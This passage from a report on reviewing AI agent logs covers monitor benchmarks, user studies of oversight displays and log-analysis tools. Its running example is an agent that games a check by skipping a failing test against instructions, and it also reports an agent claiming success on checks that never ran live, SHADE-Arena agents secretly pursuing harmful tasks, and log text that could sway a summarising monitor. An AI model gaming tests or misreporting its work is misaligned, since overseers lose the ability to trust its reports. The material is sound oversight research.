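To write the first row of that table, a summariser must recognise which of the twelve events deserves attention. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested models on a harder version of this task in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* They built a benchmark called AgentMonBench and a method of organising evidence called the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. The monitor is the model that looks for decisions a user should check.

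For an agent's log, a program builds the graph in four stages, without using a model:

1. It divides the log into units of evidence. Each paragraph of an agent's message is one unit, and so is each tool call together with its result. Every unit keeps its original text, position and an identifier.
2. It groups the units into behaviours. A behaviour consists of a user's demand, the actions the agent took and the agent's response.
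3. It groups behaviours that belong to the same task.
4. It links the tasks, recording which came first and whether one explicitly refers to another.

The monitor then reads the evidence grouped by task, with the latest task labelled as current. The graph rearranges the log more than it shortens it. Grouping by task could help in a session with many overlapping requests, but the date-parser run has only one request, so all its events would fall under one task. The graph view also drops system text at the start of the log, which could remove a standing rule such as "never change the tests" if the rule appeared only there.

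A second version of the graph organises code. It groups statements by the conditions under which they run, the operations they perform and the results they produce, then links functions that call or pass data to each other. The monitor chooses which files to read and sees the relevant functions along with their immediate neighbours in the graph.

AgentMonBench has three test sets with 100 examples each, but only FeedbackTrace uses agent logs.

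| Test set | What the monitor receives | What it must find |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Code, and a specification with some requirements removed | 484 behaviours that the specification no longer covers |
| SilentSwap | A full specification, and code with five altered behaviours per example | 500 alterations that the existing tests do not detect |
| FeedbackTrace | A real developer's session from SWE-chat, cut off before the developer objected | The decision that led to the objection, one per session |

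The researchers used models to help construct the examples, but people reviewed the reference answers. Two reviewers agreed on 92% to 94% of them.

Sun and colleagues compared eight models with and without the graph, using nine measures that run from 0 to 1. Software calculated localization F1, the localization score and the evidence hit rate. Two models acted as judges for the other six measures, and the researchers averaged their scores. The results below are averages across the eight models.

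| Test set and measure | What earns a high score | Without graph | With graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP: semantic F1 | Finding the omissions, with few false ones | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| SpecGAP: question quality | Asking a question that would settle each omission found | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| SpecGAP: localization F1 | Citing the right code | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| SilentSwap: localization score | Citing the altered lines | 0.41 | 0.56 |
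| SilentSwap: localization correctness | Locating all five alterations (half credit for three or four) | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| SilentSwap: change correctness | Describing all five alterations (half credit for four) | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| FeedbackTrace: verification point alignment | Describing the same decision, effect and choice for the user as the reference | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| FeedbackTrace: evidence support | Citing direct and sufficient evidence for that decision | 0.49 | 0.54 |
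| FeedbackTrace: evidence hit rate | Citing at least one unit from the reference evidence | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The graph helped on average, but more with finding evidence than with understanding it. In SilentSwap, the score for citing the altered lines rose by 0.15, while the score for describing the alterations rose by 0.03.

The graph did not help every model on every measure. With it, GPT-5.6 Terra did slightly worse at describing the decisions in FeedbackTrace (0.508 against 0.513) and at supporting them with evidence (0.565 against 0.588). DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did slightly worse at finding SpecGAP omissions, and GPT-5.6 Sol was no better at describing the SilentSwap alterations. These differences are small, but so are many of the gains on FeedbackTrace, where one session can change a score by at most 0.01.

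The models missed a great deal even with the graph. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 had the best evidence hit rate on real sessions, 0.61. Each cited none of the reference evidence in 39 of the 100 sessions, although the prompt had told them that every session contained a decision for the user to confirm. They may sometimes have cited other evidence that was equally good, but the judges' scores suggest that this was not the main reason for the misses.

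Sun and colleagues examined the failures of three models in more detail. With the graph, each model missed or only partly described 55 to 59 of the 100 decisions according to one judge, and 65 or 66 according to the other. In each of these cases, the model's input contained the relevant events. A better search would not have helped, because the errors were in interpreting what those events meant or why they mattered.

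Without the graph, the same three models had an average hit rate of 0.67 on the shortest third of the sessions and 0.42 on the longest third, where the median length was about 86,000 tokens. The graph raised the average on the longest third to 0.53. Longer sessions may also contain subtler decisions, so length alone may not explain the decline.

Reviewers don't know in advance whether a session contains anything to confirm, so in a separate test the researchers mixed 50 FeedbackTrace sessions that contained something to confirm with 50 that didn't. With the graph, GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the sessions with something to confirm and 16% of the others. Without the graph, it flagged 46% and 36%. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% and 84% even with the graph, so its flags gave reviewers almost no information.

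Models could achieve better results than these, because the researchers ran all eight with reasoning off or set to low and did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. Even so, reviewers should not assume that a summary identifies the important decision unless they have tested the summariser on similar logs.

Sun and colleagues also added the graph to a review procedure for OpenAI's coding agent Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In one, Codex had to check a live connection to an outside service. All four checks passed, and without the procedure Codex reported success. With the procedure, it found that the checks had reused a stored response and sent no live requests, so it reported that the connection remained unverified. Codex disclosed the main problem in all five tasks with the procedure and in none without it, but the researchers ran each version only once per task. The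 procedure also included checklists and reminders to review the work, so the graph may not account for all of the improvement.

### Tracing results to their inputs

*AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that turns a log into a provenance graph, which shows where each result came from. The graph has one kind of node for tool calls and another for their inputs and outputs, such as files and values. If a later call names a file, web address or identifier that an earlier call produced, the program links them.

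Weaker clues, such as a value that appears in both places, produce only candidate links. A model can then suggest changes to the graph, and the program accepts only those that fit the required format and the order of events. Exact links, candidate links and the model's edits remain distinct, so a reader can tell which connections depend on judgement.

In the date-parser run, matching exact file names would link the creation, use and deletion of the check script. It could miss the more important link, between the skip mark and the test result at event 9, because a command that runs every test might not name the file the agent changed.

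AgentTrails is a prototype. Wu and colleagues marked 234 correct links by hand in ten logs and called the early results promising, but they had not finished a full evaluation or tested the tool on very long logs.

### Checking for common failures

A summariser may cover the beginning and end of a run well but miss much of the middle. The FeedbackTrace results show that models miss more in longer inputs, but they don't show where in the log the missed evidence was. A team can test for this by inserting the same important event, such as an edit to a protected file, near the start, middle and end of separate copies of a log. If the summaries report the event in 19 of 20 logs when it is near the start but in only 12 of 20 when it is near the middle, the team should split logs into smaller chunks for summarising.

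A quicker way to check any summary is to look at the step numbers it cites. If a summary of a 50-step run cites nothing between steps 12 and 44, the reviewer should skim those steps in the log or have a model summarise them separately. Attaching a program-generated list of every edit, deletion and network request also helps, because the reviewer can then see these events even if the summary omits them.

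Models also invent content. The prompt in *GenMem* forbids the model to invent tools, sources, calculations or evidence, and tells it to mark a run as low-evidence if the log contains only a direct answer. Such instructions probably help, but a program should still check every quotation, number, command and file name against the cited step. The reviewer can then read the original passages for the claims the decision depends on, since a program can't tell whether an accurate quotation supports the claim.

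The same prompt has fields for the likely cause of a failed run and the remaining risks of a correct one. The log may not contain either, so the summariser may have to guess. Summaries should label such answers as interpretation, and "not in the log" should be an accepted answer. Claims that something did not happen need a different check, because no single step can prove them. To confirm "the agent never ran the tests", a reviewer has to search the complete list of commands.

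A summary can be accurate and still emphasise the wrong thing. The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). When GPT-6 Astra ran a small trial of other models, it allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. GPT-6 Astra treated this as a key finding about the models' abilities instead of a fault in its own setup. This was not a test of log summaries, but a summariser could easily make the same mistake and report the 22% as a finding about the models.

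The best way to check a summary's emphasis is to have someone read a few logs in full and write down the three or four facts that would change the decision before looking at the summaries. The share of those facts that appear near the top of the summary is a more useful score than general accuracy. As with a scanner, the team should run this check on logs it did not use to improve the prompt. The team can also require summaries to include fields for common setup faults, such as the number of runs that ended at a limit. In the Epoch AI example, a field showing that 22% of runs had used up their token budget would have made the alternative explanation much harder to miss.

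Text in a log can influence the model that summarises it. Logs contain web pages, files and messages from many sources, and some of this text may resemble instructions or make a persuasive case for a particular conclusion. The agent's own explanations can have the same effect, even when they aren't meant to mislead. The prompt should tell the model to treat everything in the log as material to describe, not instructions to follow, but the model may not always do so.

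To check whether text in the log has swayed the summary, a team can produce one summary from the full log and another from only the developer's instructions, the tool calls and short factual results such as exit codes. If the summaries differ on what the agent did or whether it broke a rule, a person should read the events in question. A match is less informative, because the reduced log may lack the evidence of a problem. The summarising model also shouldn't have tools that can send messages or change files, so that any text that sways it can affect only the summary.

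## Whether summaries and better displays help reviewers find errors

Even an accurate summary may not help a reviewer catch more faulty runs. Testing this requires watching people judge runs whose faults are already known, and few researchers have done so. The most direct evidence comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies of 12 people each. In the third, a redesigned display made reviewers slightly faster and more confident, but they approved just as many wrong answers.

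All three studies used Magentic-UI, a research agent from Microsoft that works in a web browser. The participants worked at a large technology firm and had some experience with agents.

### The ordinary display

In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves and could step in at any point. The screen showed the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Participants ran three assigned tasks at once, to imitate someone who leaves an agent working and comes back later.

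| Task | Completed attempts | Ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online cart | 9 | 1 |
| Save every tuna appetiser on a recipe site to a file | 10 | 5 |
| Calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

The errors in the aquarium task were small but enough to make the answer wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a log entry showing that three items had gone into the cart, when the cart contained two.

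The failure counts include some errors that people noticed and accepted. One person saw that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. Another received five of the six recipes and thought that was probably good enough. The counts also depend on how often the agent made mistakes. The study didn't compare the ordinary display with another, so it can't show how much that display contributed to the failures.

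### Three kinds of summary

In the second study, 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first, reviewed finished runs. They judged whether the agent's answer was correct, and could also reply that there was not enough information. The researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. One was a flowchart of the agent's main actions, and another was a short text with phrases linked to screenshots. The third listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. The full record was always available next to the summary.

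| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited text | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

People did best with the list of requirements, but it beat the flowchart by only six judgements. Each design also had its own three tasks, so the errors in the list's tasks may have been easier to find. People with the list consulted the full log more often (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the cited text), so some of the list's advantage may have come from reading the log.

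On average, participants ranked the full record last for overall preference, but the eight who were asked which display would best help them check an answer ranked it first. The researchers did not measure accuracy with the full record alone, so it isn't clear whether those eight were right.

### A combined display

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that kept the full record and added the list of requirements and assumptions. Each item linked to highlighted passages and screenshots. A green check mark meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant that this was unknown, and a red cross meant that the evidence contradicted it.

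Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the ordinary display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers balanced the tasks between the displays, so the comparison is much fairer than the second study's.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers approved | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
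| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when approving a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when approving a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Counts of wrong approvals and wrong rejections, calculated from the published averages, show that the two extra correct judgements came entirely from people rejecting fewer correct answers. People approved nearly half of the wrong answers with either display. But there were only 24 judgements per display, and the margin of error on the difference is about 28 percentage points either way, so the new display could be considerably better or worse at exposing errors than these results suggest.

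The researchers report effect sizes as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a small correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When people approved a wrong answer, their average confidence was 1.18 points higher with the new display. Dividing that by the typical spread of about 1.34 points gives 0.88, or 0.85 after the correction.

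A 95% confidence interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. For confidence in wrong approvals, the interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect could be almost zero or very large. The evidence for faster error finding (g = −0.65) is less certain because its interval, −1.54 to 0.12, includes zero, which would mean no effect.

The confidence result is the only one of the study's nine intervals that excludes zero. If the display had no effect and the nine comparisons were independent, at least one interval would exclude zero about 37% of the time. The calculation behind the confidence result also treats the 22 wrong approvals as if they came from separate people. The result is therefore a plausible warning that needs to be tested in a larger study.

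If the effect is real, it could undermine the common safeguard of sending only low-confidence approvals for a second review. With the ordinary display, people were clearly more confident in their correct approvals than in their wrong ones (5.05 against 3.64), but with the new display the two scores were almost the same. A team relying on this safeguard would then miss many of the mistakes.

The researchers wrote the study's annotations by hand and followed the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark. A summary that verified each requirement independently might help reviewers more, but an automatic summary could also add its own errors, as the lenient model judge tested by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did.

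Participants could use the browser, and many did the task themselves. This probably reduced the difference between the displays, since someone who looks up the answer doesn't depend on either one. Few people would make that effort in everyday work.

### How a summary can mislead

In the second study, people who approved a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this judgement because it shows the order of the steps but not how well the agent carried them out. For the date-parser run, it might list the same steps as for a good run: "find the fault, edit the code, run the tests, confirm the fix".

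Check marks have a similar problem, because they make an uncertain judgement look settled. One participant in the third study complained that the display seemed "100% confident" about every requirement it had ticked. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green marks raised people's confidence, but they did not test a version without the marks.

Evidence can mislead reviewers if it all comes from the agent's own search. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the summary contained everything they would have relied on themselves. Another pointed out that citations direct reviewers to the sources the agent used, although other sources might disagree. In the third study, every participant felt on at least one task that the agent had not been thorough enough. They could check the facts it had found, but not whether it had missed a better source.

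Links to the log only partly solve this problem, because they let readers check what a summary says but don't point to what it leaves out. Several tools depend on these links, including *InconLens*, a tool for diagnosing agent failures. *InconLens* (2026) acknowledges that model-written summaries sometimes contain invented details, and expects users to catch them by checking the log.

People also tend to check whatever is easiest to check. Nine of the 12 participants in the third study verified parts with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic, and they often missed errors elsewhere. Checking a sum would not reveal, for example, that it used the wrong ticket price.

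### Why extra checks often miss the fault

Such checking often failed in a larger experiment. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. Although the researchers had warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions, participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results.

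| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made any check beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest drop was between the first two rows. Nearly everyone checked something, but many only reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the code had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

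A summary could help here by stating that no test covers refunds. A summary that read "All checks passed" would probably do harm, because it would repeat the signal that had already misled people.

Participants' confidence was again a poor guide to whether they had found the defect. They rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect in place. They spent longer on the tasks where they found the defect (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8), but this includes the time they spent fixing the code, so it doesn't show that slowing reviewers down would make them more accurate.

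Participants who were more skilled in Python fixed more of the defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents did not help. The overall share of defects fixed rose from 28% in the first round of tasks to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first-round results. Practice may explain part of the rise, but feedback on missed errors takes little effort to give and is worth trying.

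People also seemed to become more careful after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the hidden defect. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

### Evidence, explanations and verdicts

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, review research on how people use machine advice, which began long before there were language-model agents. They conclude that explanations and confidence scores do not reliably help people decide when to reject advice, and can make them accept more wrong advice. They also cite a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone.

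One response was the cognitive forcing function, a design feature that makes people think before they accept advice, for example by requiring a decision before the advice appears. According to the same review, experiments by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) and by others showed that such features can reduce overreliance. Reviewers of a log could read the instruction, the edits and the test output, then record a provisional verdict before opening the summary. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest combining forcing functions with agent displays but have not tried it.

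Jain and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, also ran a careful experiment on what an assistant should show. Participants judged whether AI-written sentences were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, chose quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict, and different groups saw different parts of this output. The results below are for 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence, and its verdict was correct for 60.5% of them.

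| What people saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is estimated from the other figures. Reasoning and verdicts helped people most when the assistant was right and harmed them most when it was wrong, so the overall gain was small and could be due to chance. Quotations and search results on their own helped when the assistant was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

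This suggests that a log summary should present its evidence first and withhold any overall verdict at least until the reviewer has reached their own. But checking a sentence is much simpler than judging an agent run. The fact-checking assistant also gathered new evidence about each sentence, whereas a log summary usually presents evidence from the run itself. If the agent never visited the right page, its log won't contain the quotation that would show the error.

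Paying people a bonus for accuracy did not help. In a later round, after people had gained practice, those who worked without help were considerably better at the task than before. The quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and seeing the assistant's full output with its confidence score made people less accurate.

A later experiment by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, included 64 agent runs from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which agents may secretly pursue a harmful task alongside the one they were given. The majority verdict of several people was right on 42.2% of these runs, while GPT-5-mini, now an old and weak model, was right on 57.8%.

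The researchers then selected the items on which the model was least confident, drawing from all their tests, and showed people its two most likely answers with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own accuracy. The gain was 17.4 percentage points on items the model got right, but only 5.3 points on items it got wrong, and that smaller gain could be due to chance. People mostly improved by adopting the model's correct answers, and were not clearly better at catching its mistakes.

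Another group received each question split into smaller ones. This helped on several kinds of task but not on detecting deception, perhaps because the smaller questions covered the topic of a conversation rather than whether the AI was being deceptive. This comparison included only about 30 items from the deception tests, so the result is tentative. A log summary organised by topic could similarly cover every subtask but omit a suspicious action that fits none of them.

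### The case for summaries

The best experimental support for summaries comes from *DiLLS* (2026), a study of a tool for developers whose systems use several agents. The tool summarises a run at two levels, first the plans and then the actions within them, and links both to the original log. Twelve developers each spent up to 20 minutes diagnosing one run with the tool and another with a chronological log. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with the tool and 2.25 without it, and their average confidence was 4.50 out of 5 with the tool and 3.42 without it.

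Every run in the study had produced a wrong answer, and the developers knew this. The researchers asked them to support each failure they reported with evidence, but had no answer key for the causes. Developers who examined the same run also agreed with each other more often when they used the tool. All three named 58% of the reported failures with the tool, compared with 20% with the plain log. They may have found the real causes more reliably, or the summaries may have led them all to the same parts of the run.

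The current evidence supports using summaries to find out why a run failed much more strongly than using them to decide whether to approve a run. A reviewer who already knows the answer is wrong reads a summary with suspicion and uses it to decide where to look, while one who does not yet know whether the run failed may be reassured by the same summary.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for directing people's attention. In the study, 48 people supervised agents on live websites using four strategies that varied in how much people delegated and how closely they were involved. The choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions people encountered more reliably than it affected their ability to correct them. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but people were not correspondingly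 better at stopping those that still occurred. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether a risky moment looked like it needed their judgement. The study tested live supervision, but log summaries should also make such moments stand out.

A summary can be worth using even if it makes each judgement slightly worse, because reviewers can cover more runs. Suppose a team has ten hours to sample a large set of runs, of which one in ten is bad. At 12 minutes per log, it can read 50 logs, and if it catches 60% of the five bad runs, it finds three. At four minutes per summary, it can cover 150 runs, and if it catches only 50% of the 15 bad ones, it finds seven or eight. This doesn't apply to a team that has to approve every run before release, because the lower catch rate lets more bad runs through. The summaries also have to save a lot of time. In the third Grunde-McLaughlin study, the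 new display reduced the time taken by only 5%, although the five-minute limit on each task left little room for more.

### Testing a tool before relying on it

These experiments disagree enough that a team should test its own display on its own logs. The test needs both runs with known faults and sound runs, because without sound runs a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) uses this approach for AI-written plans and drafts, counting a missed error in faulty work as overreliance and a rejection of error-free work as underreliance.

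Old incidents are the most realistic source of faults. A team can also create new ones by changing the test environment to make an agent go wrong, for example by removing a file it needs or supplying a test that it can easily skip. This is usually safer than editing a finished log, which can leave contradictions that reveal the fault. The team should then run its real summariser on the logs, because using handwritten summaries would test how people use a good summary but not whether the tool produces one.

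In a small version of the test, 12 reviewers each judge 24 runs in sets of eight. Each set contains four faulty and four sound runs.

| | Runs 1–8 | Runs 9–16 | Runs 17–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers 1–4 | Log | Summary | Both |
| Reviewers 5–8 | Summary | Both | Log |
| Reviewers 9–12 | Both | Log | Summary |

Every run appears with every display, so an easy fault can't give one display an advantage. This matters because in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of people who fixed the defect ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, and their pilot had not revealed the difference. The order of the runs should vary between reviewers, and nobody should get feedback until the end.

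At ten minutes a run, the test takes 48 hours of staff time and produces 48 judgements of faulty runs for each display. That gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong approvals from 46% to about 20%. For the same chance of detecting a fall to 30%, the team would need about 140 judgements per display. Both figures are based on treating judgements as independent, so the real requirement is somewhat higher. A small test can therefore identify a display that makes a large difference, but it can't show that two displays are equally good.

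The main result is the number of faulty runs that reviewers approve. The team should also record wrong rejections, time, confidence, and whether reviewers with both displays opened the log. Asking reviewers to name the event that decided their verdict shows whether they rejected a run for the right reason. Comparing confidence in right and wrong approvals is more useful than average confidence alone, because it shows whether confidence could help select runs for a second review.

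The team should separate the faults the summary mentions from those it leaves out. In this invented example, the summariser reported the fault in nine of the 12 faulty runs.

| Display | Wrong approvals, fault in summary | Wrong approvals, fault not in summary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 16 of 36 | 5 of 12 | 21 of 48 |
| Summary | 5 of 36 | 11 of 12 | 16 of 48 |
| Both | 6 of 36 | 9 of 12 | 15 of 48 |

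Overall, reviewers did better with both the log and the summary. But in three runs, the summary left out the fault. Four reviewers judged each of these runs with each display. Those with only the log wrongly approved the run in five of 12 judgements, compared with nine of 12 for those who also had the summary. The second group had the evidence but relied on the summary instead. The team might accept this if the missing faults were minor, but if they included deleted customer data, it should fix the summariser or have a program list such actions separately.

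The amount of human review an agent needs also matters when a team compares agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a target of 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

Reviewers in a test expect to find faults, and half the runs contain one. Faults are rarer in ordinary work, and the visual search experiments by Wolfe and colleagues described earlier suggest that reviewers will miss a larger share of them there. The test is therefore more reliable for comparing displays than for estimating exact error rates. To get a more realistic estimate, the team can occasionally add a run with a planted fault to the normal queue. It should tell reviewers in advance that it does this and make sure that no planted fault can reach a released product.

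The team should repeat the test after a few months of use, because by then reviewers may have learned to spot the summariser's usual mistakes, or they may have stopped opening the log.

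## Turning log findings into safety recommendations

A reviewer who finds a fault in a log may recommend a way to prevent it, such as making the test files read-only. That recommendation depends on four judgements: what happened, why it happened, what would stop it from happening again, and whether the fix is worth its drawbacks. A log is usually good evidence of what happened, but it gives only partial evidence of why, and often none about the drawbacks of a fix.

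### One log, three recommendations

In the date-parser run, the agent clearly violated its instructions by skipping a failing test. At least three explanations fit the record, and each leads to different advice.

| Recommendation | Explanation behind it | What would count against it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid test edits by making the files read-only | The agent skips tests that it can't make pass | Agents rarely do this in other runs | Blocks the agent when a developer wants new tests |
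| Clarify the instruction | The agent did not think a skip mark was a change to the tests | Its reasoning describes the skip as breaking the rule | A slightly longer instruction |
| Repair the faulty test | The test demands something the developer never asked for | The specification supports the test | An engineer's time |

All three explanations could be true at once, but the recommendations would have different effects. Read-only files would have blocked the edit at event 8 whatever the agent's reason, so this advice requires the least knowledge of the cause. However, the agent might have hidden the failure another way, such as by changing the test software's settings. Repairing the test would remove the failure that led to this skip, but wouldn't stop the agent from skipping another failing test. A clearer instruction would help if the agent misunderstood the rule, but might not if it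 understood the rule and broke it anyway.

Whether a rule is worth adopting depends on facts from outside the log. Suppose a team gives its agents 1,000 tasks a month. Agents add forbidden skip marks in five of them, and each case takes two hours to discover and undo, or ten hours in total. If 300 tasks require legitimate changes to tests, and a developer spends two minutes approving each, making the test files read-only also takes ten hours a month. A narrower rule that blocks only skip marks on existing tests might need 20 approvals, or 40 minutes. For software that controls a medical device, even the broader rule would probably be worth it.

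### Finding the step that caused the failure

Reviewers often try to explain a failure by finding the step where the run went wrong, a task researchers call failure attribution. An ordinary program often stops with an error message close to the fault, but an agent can carry on for a long time after a mistake. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* gives the example of an agent that misunderstands the instruction in its first step, an error nobody detects until the agent is stuck in an endless loop. Agents also behave differently from one attempt to the next, according to the same paper, so a developer may not know whether a single failure came from a real defect, a fault in the environment or chance.

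A run can also go wrong at more than one step. The date-parser agent broke its instruction at event 8, but the cause of the failing test may lie as early as the search at event 2. Advice about event 8 might stop the agent from hiding failures, while advice about event 2 might help it fix the parser.

Models did badly at this task in 2025. Researchers published two benchmarks that year: Who&When, which tests whether models can identify the agent in a group that caused a failure and the step where it happened, and TRAIL, which tests whether they can find the faults in a log. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models scored only 11% on TRAIL, and still describes the diagnosis of single runs as hard. Models have improved a lot since 2025, so 11% is a poor guide to what they can do now. But even the best models often failed to recognise which step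 mattered in the 2026 test by Sun and colleagues described earlier, which required them to identify decisions to check rather than causes.

One response is to test the suspected step. DoVer, a debugging method from 2026 that Manglik and colleagues describe, replays a run with a targeted change. For the date parser, a developer could restart the run at event 4 with a correct edit and see whether the agent still skips a test. If the agent no longer skips the test, the edit mattered, although other changes might have worked equally well.

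Knowing where a run went wrong isn't enough to decide what to recommend. A reviewer who is certain that the run went wrong at event 8 could still reasonably choose any of the three recommendations.

### Tools that go from logs to advice

Docent, a program developed by the AI research organisation Transluce, analyses collections of agent logs. According to Transluce's *Welcome to Docent*, the program explains which failures or faults in the environment caused a set of results, and advises on prompts, tool instructions and scaffolds.

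In a 2025 demonstration, Transluce used Docent to find that an agent taking the hacking benchmark InterCode had tried to use software packages missing from the test environment. Adding the packages raised the success rate of GPT-4o, now an old model, from 68.6% to 78%, eliminating about 30% of the failures (9.4 ÷ 31.4). This result is convincing because Transluce made the change and measured its effect. The logs alone could show that the agent tried to use missing packages and then failed, but it might have failed even with the packages installed.

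The missing packages made GPT-4o look less capable than it was. That matters for safety because evaluators use benchmarks like InterCode to judge how dangerous a model's hacking skills are. The right recommendation was to repair the test rather than restrict the agent.

Some findings don't lead to a recommendation. Docent also showed that GPT-4o, after failing repeatedly at a task, began to write nonsense about "chestnut facts". A developer would want to know this, but it is hard to say what to do about it.

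The current version of Docent combines database queries with questions to a model, in what Transluce calls an analysis plan. For example, a query selects 100 runs, and a model then reads each one to check whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist. Another query collects the 100 answers, and a final call to the model groups them by root cause. Users can approve each model step before it runs and repeat the whole plan later. The final grouping is the weak point, because in this example the model receives only the 100 answers, not the logs. Any mistakes in those answers affect the groups, and a "root cause" in the output is still a hypothesis.

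Docent can also compare a failed run with a successful run on the same task. Transluce used this approach to investigate why GPT-5.1 Codex did worse than GPT-5 Codex on the Terminal-Bench benchmark. Because both runs attempt the same task, its difficulty cannot explain why only one failed, but the runs can differ in many ways that did not affect the result.

### Checking a hypothesis across many runs

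Insights Generator, which Manglik and colleagues built at Scale AI, separates proposing an explanation from checking it. One model coordinates the work. Scout models read a sample of runs and suggest hypotheses. Investigator models each check one hypothesis against every run in the collection and label it confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. The final report includes only confirmed findings, each with its frequency, the runs that show it and a suggested fix.

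For the date-parser team, one hypothesis might be that agents mostly skip tests that are faulty. In this invented example, investigators check it against 2,000 runs in which a test failed:

| Failing test | Runs | Runs with a forbidden skip mark | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Sound | 1,800 | 10 | 0.6% |

Based on these figures, repairing the tests would be the better choice, because it might prevent up to 40 of the 50 skips. But faulty tests could be more common in old, badly organised projects where agents struggle for other reasons. If so, repairs would prevent fewer skips. Kirgis and colleagues advise against making causal claims from log counts unless the evaluator has run an experiment or found a situation that closely resembles one.

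An example finding in the Insights Generator paper has a similar limit. Of 112 runs in which an agent used Python and got an expert-level academic question wrong, 94 contained code that ran without errors but used the wrong mathematics. This finding is precise and easy to check, but it describes the failure more than it explains it, because code with the wrong mathematics will usually give a wrong answer.

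Manglik and colleagues tested whether the reports helped people improve an agent. They gave professional engineers a report from either Insights Generator or a rival system, without telling them which. The engineers had 90 minutes or two hours to change the agent's scaffold. The researchers then measured the agent's performance on tasks held back from the engineers.

| Tasks | Engineers per report | Original scaffold | After rival report | After Insights Generator report |
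|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing spreadsheets | 6 | 27.0% | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| Long professional tasks | 8 | 19.4% | 18.4% | 20.5% |

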